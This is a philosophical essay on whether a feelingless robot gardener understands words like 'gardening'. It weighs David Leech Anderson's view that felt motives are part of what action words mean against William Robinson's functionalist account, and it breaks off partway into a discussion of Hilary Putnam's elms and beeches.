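# Can a Machine Without Feelings Understand Words Like "Gardening"?

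## A robot that gardens and two senses of understanding

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a machine could understand the words it uses, mostly considering words in general. In *The Role of Valence in Intentionality* (2017), David Leech Anderson, a philosopher at Illinois State University, asked about words for things people do. People garden because they like it, or because they expect to like what grows. Anderson suggested that such feelings may be part of what the word "gardening" means. If so, a machine that felt nothing would miss some of the meaning however well it gardened.

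A hypothetical robot gardener sows in spring, pulls out bindweed, leaves the seedlings alone and waters when the soil is dry. When asked who on the street is gardening, it picks out the woman tying up her beans and not the man burying a cable, as reliably as any person would. It feels nothing while it does this, neither backache nor pleasure in the beans. Does it know what gardening is?

A robot that digs and waters is not far-fetched. *Can Machines Garden?* (Adebola, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) compared a robot system called AlphaGarden with greenhouse staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who had on average ten years of professional experience. The robot and the staff each tended a plot 1.5 metres square, with the same sixteen plants in mirror image, through two cycles of sixty days. Leaves covered 81 per cent of the robot's plot and 78 per cent of the staff's in the first cycle,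 and 67 and 72 per cent in the second. The robot used 37 per cent less water than the staff in the first cycle and 44 per cent less in the second. It needed some help with pruning, and people sometimes adjusted the pruning points its software had chosen or made the cuts by hand. The team measured leaf cover, plant diversity and water use, which are all measures of performance. Whether the robot understood gardening is a separate question.

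### Consciousness, feeling and aboutness

A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for a subject to be in it. When a person falls from a branch, the experience is the feeling of falling, not the fall itself, and a falling leaf has no such feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) gives this example and also notes that people in dreamless sleep sense where their limbs are and shift them, presumably without feeling anything. The robot gardener is supposed to do all its detecting and adjusting this way, without any experience.

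Some experiences also feel good or bad. Anderson calls these valent experiences, a term he takes from psychology. Pleasure, joy and satisfaction feel good, while pain, sadness and frustration feel bad. When he looks at the rhododendron in his backyard, he can distinguish seeing the blossom's size, shape and redness from enjoying it, though the two are hard to separate in practice. On the standard view, which he later questions, a person could see the blossom perfectly well without enjoying it. But he assumes, as many philosophers do, that some attitudes require valent experience, so that nobody can fear a frost without feeling something bad or delight in a thaw without feeling something good.

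Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite the name, it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A person can think about San Francisco or the cost of living there, and a gardener in February can think about July's roses, which do not exist yet. Words also have this property, as the word "rose" is about roses.

Philosophers disagree over where this aboutness comes from. *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (Anderson, 2012) uses Jaegwon Kim's term "functional intentionality" for the most popular family of answers. On these accounts, a system believes something when one of its states carries that information about the world and plays the role of a belief in the system as a whole. For example, dry soil produces a state in a gardener that makes her fetch the watering can, and the state goes away once the soil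 is wet. For a functionalist, that pattern of causes and effects, joined to many others, makes the state a belief about dry soil, and a machine's state could qualify in the same way whether or not the machine felt anything. Late in its second cycle, AlphaGarden had a rudimentary loop of this kind, in which moisture sensors sent readings every thirty minutes and a server turned on the water when the soil needed it. One such loop is far from a belief, but a functionalist sees no barrier in principle to building the rest.

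Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that nothing is genuinely about anything without phenomenal consciousness. Anderson contrasts a thermostat with a dog walking to its supper dish. The thermostat carries the information that the room is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit but believes nothing, while the dog may well believe that there is food in the dish. A functionalist can agree that the thermostat has no beliefs, because it is too simple to have any. The two sides disagree about whether a machine could have beliefs if it did everything the dog does, and much more, without any experience.

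A sleeping gardener still believes that grass is green, though she isn't consciously thinking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), most defenders of the view explain this by saying that unconscious beliefs get their content from conscious states, for instance because they are dispositions to have conscious thoughts. As the encyclopedia defines it, the view covers only intentional states that actually exist, so it leaves open that a merely possible creature might think without consciousness. Anderson reads leading defenders as making a stronger claim about the nature of intentionality. On that reading, the robot gardener has no thoughts about gardens or anything else.

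Neither camp usually gives pleasure and pain any part in this. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality typically hold that believing there is a tree in the quad requires a conscious awareness of what "tree" and "quad" mean, whether or not the tree pleases anyone. Anderson found the contrary idea, that pleasure and pain do play a part, expressed most clearly in an older story about a robot on an errand.

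### Frp goes to the pharmacy

In *Computers, Minds, and Robots* (1992), William Robinson, a philosopher at Iowa State University, imagined a series of increasingly complex robots and asked at each step whether the added features gave the machine anything genuinely mental. Robinson tells one of them, Frp, to fetch a prescription from the pharmacy. Frp finds a map, works out the route, takes the right buses, finds the shop, pays and brings the prescription back.

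Robinson thinks that performance is enough for Frp's words to have content. When Frp uses the word "pharmacy", it stands for pharmacies. Whether Frp understands the word depends, he thinks, on what "understanding" means, because English uses that one word for both a connection to appropriate action, which Frp has, and a connection to sensation and feeling, which it lacks. Normal people have both, so in ordinary life nobody needs to say which one they mean.

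A speaker has to choose between two descriptions of Frp. Either Frp understands what it says and hears, but its actions "ultimately have no point for it", or it does not understand its words, even though its senses and actions connect it to the things they stand for. Robinson did not much mind which description people chose, as long as they distinguished the two characteristics. Anderson thinks the same ambiguity explains why readers disagree about John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known argument that a computer running a program understands nothing.

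The disagreement is about more than word choice only if the robot gardener's missing connection to feeling affects what some particular word means. Otherwise, we can say that the robot understands gardening in the first sense but not the second. The missing connection seems unlikely to matter for "pharmacy", since a pharmacy is a shop that dispenses medicines, and Frp can find one, pay in it and leave. "Treat" and "chore" seem harder, since whether something is a chore depends partly on how people feel about doing it. "Gardening" lies somewhere between these cases, and the dispute is mostly about where.

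Robinson holds that Frp's actions have no point, but his phrase "sensations and feelings" is loose enough to include seeing red, which need not feel good or bad. Anderson argues that Robinson must have had valent experience in mind, the kind that does feel good or bad, because he denies a point to Frp's actions in general and mentions utterances only as one kind of action. If Robinson had meant that Frp lacks a conscious awareness of what its words mean, he would naturally have located the trouble in speech. But a bus trip can be pointless too, and it is pointless when no one cares how it turns out. On Anderson's account, to care about an outcome just is to be made happy or sad by it, or to get pleasure, pain, satisfaction or frustration from it.

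He adds that a point is always a point for some agent, much as a sunset looks a certain way to a particular viewer. Frp's errand certainly has a point for the person waiting for the medicine.

Robinson's book introduces an interlocutor to make the case against the robot. The interlocutor argues that the structure of human behaviour ultimately depends on consequences for sensations and feelings, and that without these, actions have no ultimate purpose. A robot might go to the store, buy chops, cook them and consume them, but it would be "all performance with a hollow core of pointlessness". Its owner might have a reason to want this done, for example if it kept the robot fuelled, but the robot itself would have none. It couldn't discover a purpose by studying its own actions, because they wouldn't have one.

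The interlocutor then concludes that the robot might string together sentences that give reasons for what it does, but would not understand the last terms in them, the words for sensations and feelings. For example, a person might explain that they are buying chops to cook them, cooking them to eat them, and eating them because they are hungry and chops taste good. A machine could give all of these reasons, and the interlocutor's objection applies only to the last. This is a much weaker claim than that the machine fails to understand "buy" or "cook". The stronger claim requires showing that the feeling at the end of the chain is part of the meaning of the earlier words, and the passage contains no argument for that.

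Robinson himself disagreed with the interlocutor. He thinks that feelings are real and that no physical account captures them, but that they cause nothing, and he attributes the content of Frp's words to what Frp can do. He was blunter nineteen years later, in a comment on a paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, preserved in Harnad's *133 Comments and Responses on: Minds, Brains and Turing* (2011). There he imagines a robot without feelings that has done his shopping for years. It knows the bus schedules, and when it says it has hooked up his new speakers, it is right. He says that of course the robot understands its words, and that feelings instead determine whether it is a proper object of moral concern. In the National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011), he allowed only one exception, for sensation words such as "pain".

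### Planting in April, with a flood in May

To make the idea of a point more definite, Anderson turned from the pharmacy example to gardening. For most people, he writes, the point of spending many hours planting in April is the pleasure of seeing the flowers bloom in summer, not just the digging and weeding. If the gardener learned that a flood in May would wash everything away, the April work would be the same, but for most people it would no longer have a point.

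Frp could work in the same garden. Anderson allows it everything except feeling. Its main behavioural imperative can be to plant flowers in April. It can calculate the chance of a ruinous flood and plant only when that chance is low. When the forecast is bad, it can leave the seedlings in their trays and announce that there is no point in planting roses this year. A neighbour with the same forecast would do the same and might use the same words.

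Anderson marks the difference between them with two kinds of desire. A functional desire is a state that steers behaviour towards an outcome, whether or not the system feels anything. Frp can have a functional desire for blossoms in July. So can Robby, the mining robot in Anderson's earlier paper, whose "desire" for a rare medicinal compound is an operating parameter set by its builder, and whose language system produces sentences about loving the work. A phenomenal desire is grounded in conscious feeling, like that of the neighbour, who will enjoy the roses if they come and be sorry if they don't. Her desire steers her behaviour too, and Anderson grants that Frp's control system could have every functional property of a human gardener's desire, so that no test of behaviour would tell the two apart. But Frp would still not enjoy the rose when July came, and on the view he finds in the pointlessness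 passage, well-organised behaviour cannot make up for that.

The flood would destroy both the roses and the pleasure, so the example cannot show which of them the neighbour wanted. Suppose instead that the roses will bloom, but an illness will have dulled all her pleasures by July, so she will get no pleasure from them. Frp, which has a functional desire for blossoms, would plant them. Many people in her place would not, but others would, for the bees or for passers-by, and it is not obvious that their planting would be pointless. Anderson does not discuss a case like this, though he does qualify his own with "for most of us", and someone who loves digging might plant even in the path of the flood.

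Anderson saw two claims about meaning that one might draw from this, and he declined to say whether Robinson had intended either. The weaker claim is that a machine without feeling can have genuine thoughts but does not understand the many action words, perhaps including "gardening", whose meaning draws on felt motives. The stronger claim is that a system without valent experience has no genuine thoughts at all. Anderson described the weaker claim briefly and spent the rest of his paper on the stronger, which he admitted he might ultimately reject.

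## The claim that felt motives are part of what action words mean

Anderson's weaker claim combines a familiar principle about words for feelings with a suggestion that far more English words depend on feelings than anyone had supposed. His examples are "gardening" and "making dinner". He doesn't number his steps, but the argument goes like this:

1. To think with a phenomenal concept, a thinker must have had the experience that the concept picks out.
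2. The meanings of "gardening", "making dinner" and many similar words include phenomenal concepts of the feelings that motivate people to do these things.
3. The robot gardener has never had those feelings.
4. So the robot gardener does not understand these words, however reliably it tells gardeners from other people.

Step 1 is what Anderson calls the Phenomenal Concept Requirement, and many philosophers accept it. Step 3 is true by stipulation, since the robot feels nothing. Step 2 is new, and Anderson says only that it "may be" true. He draws his conclusion about machines that lack consciousness altogether, but the argument would apply equally to a creature that consciously saw and heard without ever liking or disliking anything.

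### Bats, Mary and the words for feelings

A phenomenal concept picks out an experience by how it feels. A dentist can think of a patient's pain as what the injection will stop, or as activity in a certain nerve, and neither thought draws on how pain feels. If she remembers her own toothache and thinks of the patient's pain as feeling like that, she is using a phenomenal concept.

Anderson illustrates the Requirement with bats, an example that Thomas Nagel made famous among philosophers in 1974. Bats find moths by calling and listening for the echo. A zoologist can measure the calls and trace the signal through the bat's brain without learning what it is like to sense a moth this way, if it is like anything. Anderson says that humans therefore lack "full mastery" of the phenomenal concept of echolocation, even though we can discuss it.

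Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment makes the same point about a human being. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Then she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red, and he concluded that some facts are not physical. The Requirement doesn't depend on that conclusion, which Jackson later gave up. A philosopher who thinks that all facts are physical can say that Mary has gained a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. The Requirement implies only that she could not think of red in that way before she had seen it.

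This is why Anderson calls the Requirement a weak concession that functionalists can make. A functionalist can hold that a robot has beliefs about soil and bus timetables but none about how pain feels, just as people have none about how echolocation feels. Robinson is a functionalist of this kind. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, he imagines C3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, asking someone to take morphine to a friend in terrible pain. He writes that the robot at best knows that people will do a great deal to avoid pain, "whatever that is". Some philosophers reject the concession and deny that phenomenal concepts depend on experience at all.

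Most people who argue that understanding a word can require feeling apply the claim only to words for experiences. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT lacks robust concepts of emotions, partly because it has never felt any, and finds it hard to imagine what "love" could mean to such a system. But Currie also suggests that emotion concepts may be unusual in depending on feeling. Anderson proposes that they are not so unusual, and that a word for digging and planting could depend on feeling too.

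As Anderson words it, the Requirement calls for experience of the very thing the concept picks out, which may be too strict. Bailey (2023), in *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination*, describes a dispute over whether someone who has never eaten durian can imagine its taste. Pessimists say they can't, but the philosopher Amy Kind thinks people can get a fair idea of a new fruit's taste by combining flavours they know, such as the tartness of a strawberry and the sweetness of a banana. Julia Langkau extends the idea to emotions, so that someone who loves the summer Olympics but not hockey can draw on that enthusiasm to imagine loving hockey.

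If Kind and Langkau are right, a person who has never gardened could work out roughly what the pleasures of gardening are like from those of, say, cooking or a walk after rain. The robot gardener could not, because it has no pleasures to start from. So the Requirement could be loosened to say that a thinker must have had either the experience or others similar enough to build it from, and it would still exclude the robot. Anderson would do better with this looser version, because the strict one, combined with step 2, might imply that nobody who has not enjoyed gardening understands "gardening", which is hard to believe.

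### Asking why until the answers run out

The support for step 2 starts from the interlocutor's point in Robinson about where a series of reasons ends, which applies to gardening as well as to chops. If someone asks the woman tying up her beans why she is doing it, she says that otherwise the wind will flatten them. She doesn't want them flattened because she wants beans in August. She could buy beans, but her own taste better and she likes picking them. If someone then asks why she wants to eat things that taste good, or to do things she likes, she will probably find the question odd. The robot gardener could give the same answers, but by the Requirement, it would not understand "taste good" or "likes" in terms of how these things feel.

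As with the chops, the argument still needs a connection between the end of the explanation and the earlier words. The most promising one comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense of asking for a reason. She then argued that many ordinary descriptions of what people do depend on this question. Describing someone as building a house or writing on a blackboard already uses the concept of human action. "Gardening" seems to be a description of the same kind, since wind can scatter seed and rain can water it, but neither is gardening. A machine with no idea that people act for reasons would therefore miss part of the word's meaning.

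Anscombe also thought that we can keep asking a man what he wants something for until he tells us what is desirable about it, and that the question "What for?" then no longer makes sense. In a passage that *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) calls famous, she wrote that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be mistaken about whether the thing has that good quality, but the quality must really be one of the many forms of good.

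We can use these materials to build an argument that neither Anderson nor Robinson gives. To call something gardening is to call it an intentional action. Intentional actions belong to a practice of giving reasons, and those reasons end in something the agent finds desirable. If finding a thing desirable were always a matter of how it feels, or how one expects it to feel, then fully understanding "gardening" would require some grasp of feeling, which would support step 2.

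Anscombe would have rejected the last step. She held that good takes many forms, none of them compulsory, and she criticised Aristotle's attempt to prove that all of a person's actions aim at one final end. Her example of an answer that ends the questioning comes from a Nazi, who says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. He is calling the act fitting, and he need not expect to enjoy it. Anscombe also denied that calling an action intentional reports an extra feature that was present when the person acted, and she thought it useless to explain intention by looking inward. Her work is therefore hard to cite in support of the claim that feelings are part of what action words mean.

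Other people's reasons also end in various places. The Oxford philosopher J. C. Gosling gives several examples in a discussion of Anscombe in *Desirability Characterisations*. A man runs for a bus because he wants to get to a concert, and he wants to go because he enjoys concerts. His reasons end in a feeling. A farmer goes to market to buy a Jersey cow because any farm like his could do with one, and his reasons end there, with no mention of a feeling. A hedonist might insist that the farmer wants a better farm for the income, and the income for the comfort, but Gosling holds that it is up to the hedonist to prove that all the apparently different goods reduce to pleasure.

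Gosling's most relevant example is a man on holiday who wanders round a small town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. Someone asks him what he wants breakfast for, and he has never thought about it. When prompted, he agrees that he enjoys breakfast and that it keeps him going through the morning, but neither was his reason for setting out. He just always has breakfast. Plenty of people make dinner out of the same sort of habit, and they know what making dinner is.

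Anderson could reply that he wrote of the experiences that "ultimately motivate" such behaviour. If food had never satisfied hunger or given pleasure, there might be no custom of dinner for anyone to follow out of habit. That is plausible as an explanation of why people have dinners, but less so as an account of what the man on holiday, or the cook on a Tuesday, means by the word.

Another of Gosling's examples helps explain why. A chess teacher asks a pupil why he moved his knight, and the pupil says he wanted to threaten the queen, because such threats help to win. If a bystander then asks what good it is to play chess at all, he has usually changed the subject from the thinking behind the move to the importance of chess in the pupil's life. In the same way, "Why are you tying up the beans?" is a different kind of question from "Why do you garden?" Feelings come up mostly in answer to the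 second question, and people can understand a great deal about what a gardener is doing without asking it.

### Understanding gardeners and understanding "gardening"

*Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (Olivia Bailey, 2022) helps clarify what the robot would be missing. Bailey uses "humane understanding" to mean directly grasping that another person's emotion makes sense. She argues that it comes only from empathy, by which she means imagining the other person's perspective in an emotionally charged way.

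Bailey holds that having an emotion involves seeing its object in a certain light. Someone afraid of a dog sees its big jaws and sharp teeth as making it dangerous. Gaps in a rope bridge look terrifying to a timid person and enticing to a thrill-seeker. Similarly, a keen gardener might look at a bare bed in February and see promise where her husband sees mud. To understand her humanely, he would have to imagine how the mud could look promising. Bailey thinks people have a profound need for others to understand them in this way, so she may well want him to do so.

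The robot gardener can't do this, because mud looks neither promising nor unpromising to it. It may still predict better than the husband that she will order too many seeds. But if understanding why people garden means humane understanding, the robot doesn't understand why they do.

The robot's lack of humane understanding doesn't by itself show that it fails to understand the word "gardening". Suppose the husband, too, still can't see what anyone gets out of gardening after thirty years. He lacks humane understanding of his wife's gardening, but he must understand the word, because otherwise gardening wouldn't be what puzzles him. Similarly, people who are baffled by golf or by swimming in icy lakes understand the words for those activities.

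A defender of Anderson can answer that the husband has pleasures of his own. When he says that he can't see what she gets out of it, he knows what it is to get something out of an afternoon, and the robot doesn't. This answer is fair and fits the looser version of the Requirement, but it reduces what step 2 claims. Since the husband has never had the particular pleasure of gardening, the feeling in the meaning of "gardening" must be something more general, such as enjoyment of what one does, and presumably the meaning of "golf" includes it too. Everything that distinguishes gardening from golf would then be available to the robot. It would be missing one concept that is part of what many words mean, which is a smaller loss than Anderson's remarks about vocabulary suggest.

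One case seems to favour Anderson. An anthropologist might learn to recognise every instance of a village ceremony from the clothes and gestures, but have no idea what it is for. Most of us would say that she doesn't yet know what the ceremony is. If the robot gardener could likewise only match movements, we should say that it doesn't yet know what gardening is.

But the robot has the information that the anthropologist lacks. It can say that people garden for food and flowers, that most of them enjoy it, and that the man at number nine does it because his doctor told him to. It lacks only a grasp of how enjoyment feels. For step 2 to hold, the meaning of "gardening" must include how that enjoyment feels, and not just the fact that people enjoy gardening. The anthropologist example doesn't support this, because she would learn what the ceremony was if the villagers told her its purpose, even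 if it involved a feeling she had never had. Whether the meanings of English words include such feelings is partly a question for linguistics, and whether motives are feelings is a separate dispute.

### Sorting every case and missing the meaning

Philosophers have long separated what a word applies to from what it means. This distinction would allow a machine to distinguish gardening "as reliably as any human", as Anderson puts it, without understanding what gardening is. W. V. Quine gave the standard example of the distinction in 1951, with the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". If every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa, the two phrases apply to the same animals. They still differ in meaning, since a heart pumps blood and kidneys filter it.

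Suppose a machine scans animals for kidneys and prints "has a heart" whenever it finds them. It never makes a mistake, because the animals that have kidneys are exactly those that have hearts. But it has no information about hearts and couldn't print an answer if we asked what a heart does, so its accuracy doesn't come from understanding the phrase.

The kidney scanner would go wrong if someone engineered an animal with a heart and no kidneys. The robot gardener need not have this weakness. We can suppose that it handles invented cases as well as any person does, such as judging whether a thief burying jewels under a rose bush or a colonist growing moss on Mars is gardening. The phrases "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" are a closer comparison. In ordinary flat geometry, every possible triangle that fits one phrase also fits the other, but a child who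 has not learned about angles can understand only the first. Similarly, before Mary left her room, she could have sorted tomatoes by colour with an instrument for measuring light, including any tomato we might invent, but she still could not have thought of red as something that looks like that.

These examples show that perfect sorting does not guarantee understanding, which makes Anderson's conclusion coherent but doesn't make it true. We can say what the kidney scanner is missing, and check that it is missing, without settling any dispute about the mind. In the case of "gardening", people disagree about the missing ingredient itself. The robot would also answer questions much better than the scanner. It could explain what compost does and why a flood in May matters to someone who planted in April.

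### All of the meaning or some of it

Anderson's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody understands a word without grasping its whole meaning. Without this assumption, the robot might still understand most of what "gardening" means.

Robinson is inconsistent about whether a robot would fail to understand these words completely or only in part. He claims total failure when he says that the machine "will not understand what gardening is" and that a robot would have "a much reduced working vocabulary", as if it would lack the words altogether. But he also says that these words are "subtly infused" with meaning from feelings, which suggests that feelings add only a little to the meaning, and he compares the robot's position with our lack of "full mastery" of a bat's concept. In a footnote, he first says that a person without the experience is "incapable of understanding"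 the relevant content, then in the next sentence makes the experience a condition for "fully grasping" the meaning of the terms. He is more consistent about "pain", and says only that the robot "doesn't fully understand" it.

The argument implies that the robot's failure is total because, under the Requirement, a thinker without a phenomenal concept cannot have any thought that includes it. If the concept of gardening includes the concept of a felt pleasure, the robot cannot even believe that the woman on the street is gardening. It can only have a similar belief, about an activity just like gardening but without the feeling. This is hard to accept about a machine that picks her out, predicts what she will do next and hands her the twine.

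Total failure would also be hard to confine to a few words. A trowel is a tool for gardening, so a machine that could not think about gardening could hardly know what a trowel is. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. People mostly want medicines because they feel ill or fear becoming ill, so the failure could extend even to "pharmacy", the word that seemed to give Frp no trouble. Anderson expected "a significant percentage" of English terms to be affected, with the robot keeping genuine thoughts about everything else. But if the failure spreads from each affected word to related ones, the robot may have little left to think about except things like stones and numbers, and the weaker thesis becomes nearly as strong as the stronger one.

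The view that understanding can be partial avoids both problems. On this view, the robot understands that gardening is growing plants for food or flowers, and that people usually like doing it, but it doesn't understand how liking something feels. How much it misses would vary from word to word. The feeling is most of what "pain" means, so a robot that had never felt pain would miss most of the word's meaning. It would miss much less of the meaning of "gardening", and perhaps almost none of the meaning of "trowel".

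## The case that correct use is enough for understanding

Some philosophers would say that even "partial understanding" gives the robot gardener too little credit, and that it understands "gardening" as well as anyone. One argument is that a word gets its meaning from how people use it, and the robot uses "gardening" as people do. Another is that speakers can borrow a word's meaning from each other, regardless of their own experience.

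### Rooks and sick bays

In his essay for the National Humanities Center, Robinson had no doubt that C3PO understood "Luke" and "sick bay", whether or not it understood "pain". C3PO says it has reached the sick bay when it has, and when it says it is going there, it goes, so anyone who ignored its reports would soon regret it. If it called everyone Luke, or announced the sick bay wherever it was, people would treat its words as noises.

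Robinson thinks "sick bay" is meaningful when C3PO says it because of the word's place in a network that links it to things that set off the robot's detectors, arguments in which the word occurs, announcements of what the robot is about to do, and what it then does. He took a comparison with chess from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A rook usually looks like a castle tower, but a bottle top would do if nobody could mistake it for another piece. It is a rook because players move it only in certain ways, in a game where the other pieces have their own moves. The rules for words are far more complicated, and some of them connect words to the world, such as the rule that you say you are in the sick bay only when you are.

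Philosophers call this kind of theory a conceptual-role account of meaning. It works best for words like "and". A speaker who accepts "the beans are up" and "the peas are up" will also accept "the beans and the peas are up", and from that longer sentence she will infer either of the shorter ones. If she does this reliably, she means by "and" what everyone else means, and it is hard to see what more she could need to grasp.

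Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that even "and" needs more than a pattern of moves. An electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same pattern, and it may not represent anything. The pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it joins already mean something. This objection is serious for claims about chatbots that have only connected words with other words, but less damaging to Robinson's account, because his network includes things as well as words, and the robot gardener says "beans" about beans it has watered.

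Robinson relied on the same difference when the philosopher Thomas Kapitan, commenting on the essay, asked how C3PO was any better than a cash machine or Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following rules. Robinson agreed that this person doesn't understand Chinese, even after memorising all the rules. If someone writes to him in Chinese that he should raise his left hand if he would like a hamburger, he won't raise it, however hungry he is, because he can connect the Chinese words only with other Chinese words. A robot can connect words with things and actions, so Robinson thought that Searle had given no good reason to deny that robots understand. There may still be other reasons to doubt it.

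### Where the exception for "pain" stops

Robinson wrote that robots of this kind "expect, but they do not fear". Anderson's weaker claim extends his exception for "pain" to "gardening". Robinson doesn't say what determines the boundary, but his account suggests a test.

One of the rules for "pain" is that a speaker can say "I'm in pain" when she is. The robot is never in pain, so it can say this only as a lie or in a play. It knows the rule but can't use it, like someone who knows how a rook moves but never has one to play with. "Gardening" has a similar rule, which the robot can follow because it can garden and say "I'm gardening" when it does. "Treat" and "chore" are mixed cases. The robot can tell what would be a treat for a child, but it can't truthfully call anything a treat for itself.

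A defender of Anderson might reply that the robot can't truthfully say "I garden because I love it" either, but the trouble in that sentence comes from the word "love". A contract gardener who hates the work can truthfully say that she has been gardening, and nobody would think she was misusing the word. By this test, the boundary falls roughly where Robinson put it.

The chess analogy has a weakness, but it doesn't help Anderson. In 1959 the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out that someone could learn to sort final positions into wins and losses without knowing what winning is. He would also have to learn that players try to win. Anderson likewise says that the robot sorts perfectly but misses the point. The point that Dummett's learner misses is that players aim at checkmate. A chess program also aims at checkmate, in the sense that it picks moves that lead there, and nobody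 supposes that it would be sorry to lose. So an account of chess has to mention what players are trying to do, and an account of gardening probably does too, but Dummett's example gives no reason to think that the trying must involve feeling.

Other philosophers would drop the exception even for "pain". Jacob Berger, another commentator on Robinson's essay, argued that if complex behaviour is good evidence that a machine means what it says, it should also be good evidence that the machine has sensations. Robinson answered that pain is not behaviour, and that no amount of complexity in the behaviour explains how the pain got there. If Berger is right, a robot gardener that did everything a person does might have feelings, in which case Anderson's question about it would not arise.

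### Thinking without senses

Robinson's robot has no sensations, but it does have cameras and microphones. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) considers a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and doesn't even have mental images. Chalmers traces the idea to Avicenna, who in the eleventh century described a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they did not touch. Avicenna thought that this man would still affirm that he existed. The man is not quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

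Chalmers describes a purer case, a computer system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a system without contradiction. Chalmers holds that what we can conceive of this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and he looks for such a reason in several theories of the mind.

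Concept empiricism is the theory closest to Anderson's concerns. Its weak form holds that some concepts are partly made up of sensory experience or sensory representation, and "red" is a good candidate. Its strong form holds that all concepts are partly sensory in this way, which is much harder to believe of a concept like "two". Chalmers thinks the psychological evidence supports only the weak form in humans, and adds that even if the strong form were true of humans, it might not be true of other thinkers.

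He admits that a pure thinker could not fully possess the concepts "red", "painful" or "loud", and arguably not "walking", "dancing" or "singing", since it would have no perception of a body or of moving one. If it could also exchange text with people, it could pick up concepts like "water" and "Barack Obama" from them. But it would still have only a partial grasp of "red" and "walking", much like Mary's grasp of red in her black-and-white room.

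Most of this argument carries over from sensing to feeling. The strong thesis would now be that every concept is partly made up of pleasure, pain or something similar. Arithmetic is as much a problem for this thesis as for the original, because nobody needs to have enjoyed anything to think that two and two make four. The argument still has a gap, since a pure thinker might feel satisfied when it finished a proof. Chalmers mentions a case from another philosopher, Uriah Kriegel, that nearly closes this gap. Kriegel imagined a mathematical genius called Zoe who has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotions, though she had sensory experiences in the past. If a being like Zoe could do mathematics without that past, then thought does not require valent experience, and Anderson's stronger claim is false.

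The weaker claim still stands, because it is only that some concepts, including "gardening", depend on feeling. Chalmers's list of limits doesn't support it, though. His pure thinker has trouble with "dancing", a bodily activity like gardening, because it has no body to perceive. The robot gardener has a body, and it detects where its arms are and how hard a root is pulling. This counts as sensing under Chalmers's working definition, which includes any input from the outside world, with or without experience.

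Someone might insist that fully understanding "digging" requires consciously feeling the spade. That would be a reason to think the robot falls short, but it has nothing to do with motives, because a creature that felt the spade and the cold soil with complete indifference would meet this requirement.

### What the robot can do with the word

On a conceptual-role account, the robot must do much more than pick gardeners out of a crowd. Neither Robinson nor Anderson discusses how a robot would handle a range of harder cases, but such cases are easy to construct, and by hypothesis the robot gardener should manage them as well as a person would.

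When the forecast is bad enough, the machine cancels its own planting, as Frp would. It can also work out whose plans a flood would spoil. If the river is going to rise in May, it warns the woman with the beans but not the man next door, who is digging over his plot for exercise, and it tells the couple sowing a water meadow to carry on.

A woman across the road is pushing plastic tulips into the bed by her front door. The robot says that she is decorating, and that watering them would be either a joke or a cause for concern. When it learns that she weeds around the tulips every Sunday, it hesitates, as most people would, and then says that the weeding is gardening, although putting in plastic tulips is not.

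Next the robot considers a warehouse where pumps feed forty thousand lettuces under lamps, and calls this farming, or perhaps manufacturing. But it says that a retired man who grows six lettuces on his windowsill with a small pump of the same design is gardening, or near enough. The robot distinguishes the two by their scale, by who will eat the lettuces, and by why the man grows them when the shop sells them for less. It can't be relying on the plants or the technique, because those are the same in both places.

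Finally, a widower asks it in February whether he should dig up his wife's roses. It advises him not to decide this winter. It adds that pruning them now will keep them healthy whatever he chooses, and that he can take cuttings before he leaves if he sells the house. It mentions that some people in his position find the work a comfort and others can't face it, and it offers to do the pruning this year.

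It is hard to say what this robot still has to learn about gardening. It has never grieved, so it can't have what Bailey calls humane understanding of the widower. But its shortcomings are with "grief" and "comfort", and it seems to know perfectly well what he would be doing if he pruned the roses himself.

A defender of Anderson would do better to go back to the lettuces than to invent a harder case, which the robot would also pass. The robot distinguished the windowsill from the warehouse partly by asking why the man bothers, so motives seem to affect whether "gardening" applies. People know from their own lives what it is to bother with something because they enjoy it, but the robot has only been able to collect facts about such people, as Mary could collect facts about red.

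She can add that Robinson already accepts that skilful performance doesn't guarantee complete understanding. C3PO might judge who needs morphine most urgently, get every dose right and say the right things at the bedside, and Robinson would still say that it didn't fully understand the word "pain". Chalmers makes a related point about Mary. If she is a perfect reasoner, seeing red for the first time may not enable her to answer any question that she couldn't answer before, yet she gains a concept.

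Robinson's side can reply that "pain" has a use unavailable to the robot, the sincere "I'm in pain", and that "gardening" has no such use. I think this reply returns the burden of proof to Anderson, though it doesn't refute him.

If the missing part of "gardening" never shows up in anything the robot says or does, only an argument about the word's meaning could show that something is missing. The robot's successes can't settle that argument for either side.

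### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Even if a feeling is part of what "gardening" means, the robot might be able to rely on people who have the feeling for that part of the meaning. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet when he said there were elms in the park, he was talking about elms, and he was wrong if the trees were beeches. He could rely on people who knew about trees to tell the two apart.

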